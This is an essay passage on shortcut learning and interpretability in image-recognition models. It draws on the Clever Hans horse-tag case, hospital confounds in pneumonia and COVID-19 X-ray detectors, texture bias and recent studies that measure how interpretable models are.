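There is better evidence that opacity hides errors. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the older model.

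The deep network's attribution map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. The older model no longer recognised a horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it misclassified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

The test photos came from the same collection as the training photos and carried the same tags, so the benchmark could not reveal the fault. Nobody had noticed it for almost a decade. The maps revealed it without an outside test set, and the edited pictures confirmed it. An outside test on horses without tags might have shown a drop in accuracy, but not the reason for it.

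The deep network had a shortcut too. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. On photographs of aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to treat the strip as evidence of an aeroplane. People had checked its maps for all 20 types of object without noticing the shortcut. The researchers found it only when a program grouped similar maps together.

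*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that in an extreme case, such as the horse tag, an explanation can expose a shortcut from a single image. But someone has to check an image that the shortcut affects. If it affects a fifth of the images, a person who checks 20 at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one case. If it affects one image in 100, the chance is only 18%.

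### Hospital marks and scanners

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network like CheXNet on X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

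The first figure was high partly because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. An AUC measures how often a model ranks a film with pneumonia above one without it. In about 73 of every 100 such pairs, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a model that ranked films only by hospital would get all 73 right. It would also get about half of the 25 pairs from the same hospital right by chance, and the remaining two wrong. Its AUC would be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a ranking that ignored the images.

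The network's AUC was only 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on NIH's. Separate results for each hospital would therefore have revealed a problem, even without films from Indiana.

To test whether the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers built five training sets. Each had pneumonia in 5% of cases, but the share of those pneumonia cases that came from each of the two hospitals varied between sets.

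| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training set, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and, generally, the worse it did in Indiana. Only the network trained on the balanced set performed equally well in both tests.

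Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and used maps to see which parts of the image it relied on. The network was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify its source with 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. Because the maps came from this network and not the one that diagnosed pneumonia, they show only which clues the pneumonia network could have used.

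Another network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department too could serve as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers learned what distinguished the two sets of films only by looking at them. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. A model used only in the hospital where it was trained can therefore still depend on a shortcut.

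In this study, an outside test revealed the fault, and maps and manual review suggested causes. The outside test was not fully reliable either. Indiana contributed only 39 films with pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. A network trained on NIH films alone performed about as well in Indiana as at NIH (0.725 against 0.750), but significantly worse at Mount Sinai (0.695). A developer who tested it only in Indiana would have concluded that it worked elsewhere.

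### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors using 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites and about 112,000 X-rays from the NIH. The detectors did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

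The researchers also trained detectors on the Valencia films, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. These detectors did badly on the first collection, so choosing patients from one region had not solved the problem. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on ready-made image features, generalised no better than the deep network.

The outside test showed the drop, and explanations showed its probable cause. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows, the corners of the film and the diaphragm. The researchers then tested the markers' effect by editing films. In one pair, swapping the marker on a COVID-19 patient's film with the marker on another patient's multiplied the detector's odds of COVID-19 for the second patient by about a million, far more than expected from swapping random patches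 of the same size.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that some shortcuts can still work when a detector is tested on X-rays from another hospital. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector that relies partly on sex will keep some of its accuracy at the second. They concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

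The models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that their clinical use was rare or nonexistent. But they wasted research effort. A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason.

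Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for one kind of difference between films with and without COVID-19. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists put together, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. This method works without explaining any diagnostic model, but it finds only the differences that somebody has thought to test for.

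### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Published successes may make explanations look more dependable than they are, because researchers who miss a shortcut have nothing to report. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem by planting shortcuts in training images, such as a small tag or a blurred background, and confirming that the resulting models relied on them. It then tested whether attribution maps, concept directions and rankings of influential training images would reveal the shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for.

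None of the three did so reliably. They were especially poor at revealing the blur. Because it has no outline and covers most of the picture, a map that highlights the background does not show a person what is wrong with it. Attribution maps also raised false alarms by seeming to show that a model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

These results fit the earlier cases. The horse tag was small, visible, always in the same place, and obviously unrelated to horses. DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a problem when they drew their maps. The blue strip beside the aeroplanes was less obvious, and people missed it. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector might seem fine on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only after looking at many.

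Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal a fault that nobody has imagined, unless the fault also helps the model there. An explanation can reveal such a fault even if it exists at every hospital, provided someone recognises it on the map. A developer who uses both methods and then edits the suspected feature has much better evidence than one who relies on either alone.

### Texture instead of shape

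Studying how networks behave has also changed what researchers believe about them. Pictures like Zeiler and Fergus's, in which later layers responded to dogs' faces and whole keyboards, supported the idea that networks recognise objects by assembling their shapes. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested this idea in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018), using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that named one of the two objects, about 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% of a ResNet-50's. The rest matched the texture.

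This explained some puzzling results, such as why BagNet loses fairly little accuracy even though it ignores how the parts of an image are arranged. To reduce the reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of different paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A network trained only on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Another, trained on both kinds of picture and then adjusted on the originals, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than one trained only on the originals (76.7% against 76.1%), and better at locating objects in another collection.

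This discovery supports the claim that understanding helps research, but it weakens the case for looking at a network's internal parts. The experiment needed only pictures and the labels the network gave them, so anyone could repeat it on a secret model. Pictures of internal features had encouraged the mistaken belief. Making models larger later achieved much of what the remedy had. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape 87% of the time, but they would not have known to measure this without the earlier experiment.

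### Progress through data and scale

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2013 even though its best models are still black boxes. Zeiler and Fergus themselves credited the revival of convolutional networks to larger training sets, faster processors and better ways to prevent overfitting. In 2015, He and colleagues reduced the top-five error rate on ImageNet to 3.6% by combining several very deep networks called ResNets. They had noticed from a graph of error rates, rather than from a picture of what a network had learned, that adding layers could make a network worse even on its own training images. They solved this by letting signals skip layers.

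Vision transformers depended even more on scale. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet alone, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets, but it overtook them after training on up to 300 million images. CLIP, one of the first foundation models, learned from 400 million image-text pairs.

Janizek drew a similar lesson from the COVID-19 detectors. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he said that new network designs had a limited effect, while changing the data and collecting better data had "a very sizable impact". But more data from the same flawed sources would not have helped. The researchers had to know about the marks and how patients were positioned to tell what better data would look like.

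Zeiler and Fergus's description was therefore largely accurate, since much of the later progress came from trying things and keeping what worked. But they underestimated how fast this could be once researchers had a shared benchmark and enough computing power. The horse photographs show the drawback of this approach. Researchers can use a benchmark to find out which design scores higher, but not whether it will keep its advantage on pictures from somewhere else. A fair test of whether opacity slows research would give similar teams the same budget, let only some of them use tools for inspecting their networks, and compare the results. The history of the field is not such a test, so it cannot show how much faster progress would have been with better understanding.

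### Recent repairs and findings

Some improvements since 2025 did begin with examining a model's internals. Researchers had noticed that attention maps of large vision transformers often highlighted a few patches of empty background, and had fixed this by retraining the models with extra blank tokens. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the patches to a small set of neurons and moved the activity of those neurons to an extra token while the model was running. This cleaned up the maps and improved results on several tasks without retraining, and the models performed about as well as those retrained with extra tokens.

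DINOv3 (2025) describes a model that became better at classifying whole images as training went on, but worse at outlining the objects in them. Over the same period, pictures of the similarity the model computed between patches of an image became noisier. Adding a training step that keeps these similarities close to those of an earlier version of the model restored the lost performance. As with the COVID-19 detectors, a test score revealed the fault and inspection helped to identify it.

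Arya and colleagues' work on B-cos networks is closer to medicine. They largely removed a grid pattern from their explanation maps, and this pattern came from the same kind of fault that Zeiler and Fergus had found 12 years earlier. An ordinary classifier can have this fault without anyone noticing, because its users see only the score.

In 2026, Gu and colleagues used masks to correct false reports of objects. The masks would be harder to use as a repair in practice, because the tests began with answers already known to be wrong, and a user would first have to find out which answers were wrong.

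Inspection has also produced findings about how networks process images. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a sparse autoencoder to separate 32,000 features in DINOv2. The model estimated distance using three kinds of visual cue that neuroscientists also know from human vision. It sometimes classified an object using features that were active everywhere except on the object. An attribution map for such a feature would highlight the background, which a person could easily mistake for evidence of a shortcut. These findings are about a network, not disease, but they could help auditors avoid false alarms.

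### Are models becoming easier to understand?

*From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that researchers have put nearly all their effort into building and comparing interpretability tools, and little into measuring how interpretable the models are and whether newer ones are any better, even though the tools were meant to answer that question. After more than a decade, the field has a mature set of tools, including attribution maps, pictures of features, concepts and circuits (groups of connected units that do a job together). *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, a tutorial at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, similarly calls the field fragmented and notes that it has no standardised evaluation.

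Colin, Oliver and Serre propose two lines of work. The first is to compare what different models represent and compute, which existing tools can already do. The second, which is harder, is to find out whether the people who rely on a model can understand it. They insist that researchers must measure this directly instead of inferring it. By these people they mean independent evaluators, on whom certification depends, not experts who confirm what they already expect.

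Few such comparisons exist, which supports their complaint. Network Dissection, an early one, compared the units of four networks with a fixed list of human-labelled concepts in 2017. In 2023, another group asked people about 720 features from nine models and concluded that scale alone had not made them easier to understand. In 2026, Colin and colleagues studied about 6,000 features in six foundation models. Oliver and Serre also worked on that study, so the three are recommending their own kind of research, but the gap still exists.

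Regular measurement would give developers a target, as ImageNet did for accuracy. Besides features confined to a small part of the image, the study of foundation models suggests aiming to match people's broad sense of which things are alike, such as whether a buffalo has more in common with a spider than with grass. Across the six models, this match correlated at 0.84 with how well people could locate a feature, but with so few models the relationship needs further testing. Developers who trained for such a score could also raise it without making their models clearer, just as some explanation methods do well on the deletion test because their designers optimised for it.

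The existing studies also did not test the kind of people Colin, Oliver and Serre want to test. In the study of foundation models, paid participants looked at everyday photographs online and did not have to decide whether a model was safe to use. Researchers could give independent inspectors several X-ray models, some with a planted shortcut, and count the faulty models they found and the sound ones they rejected. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether models were becoming easier to check.
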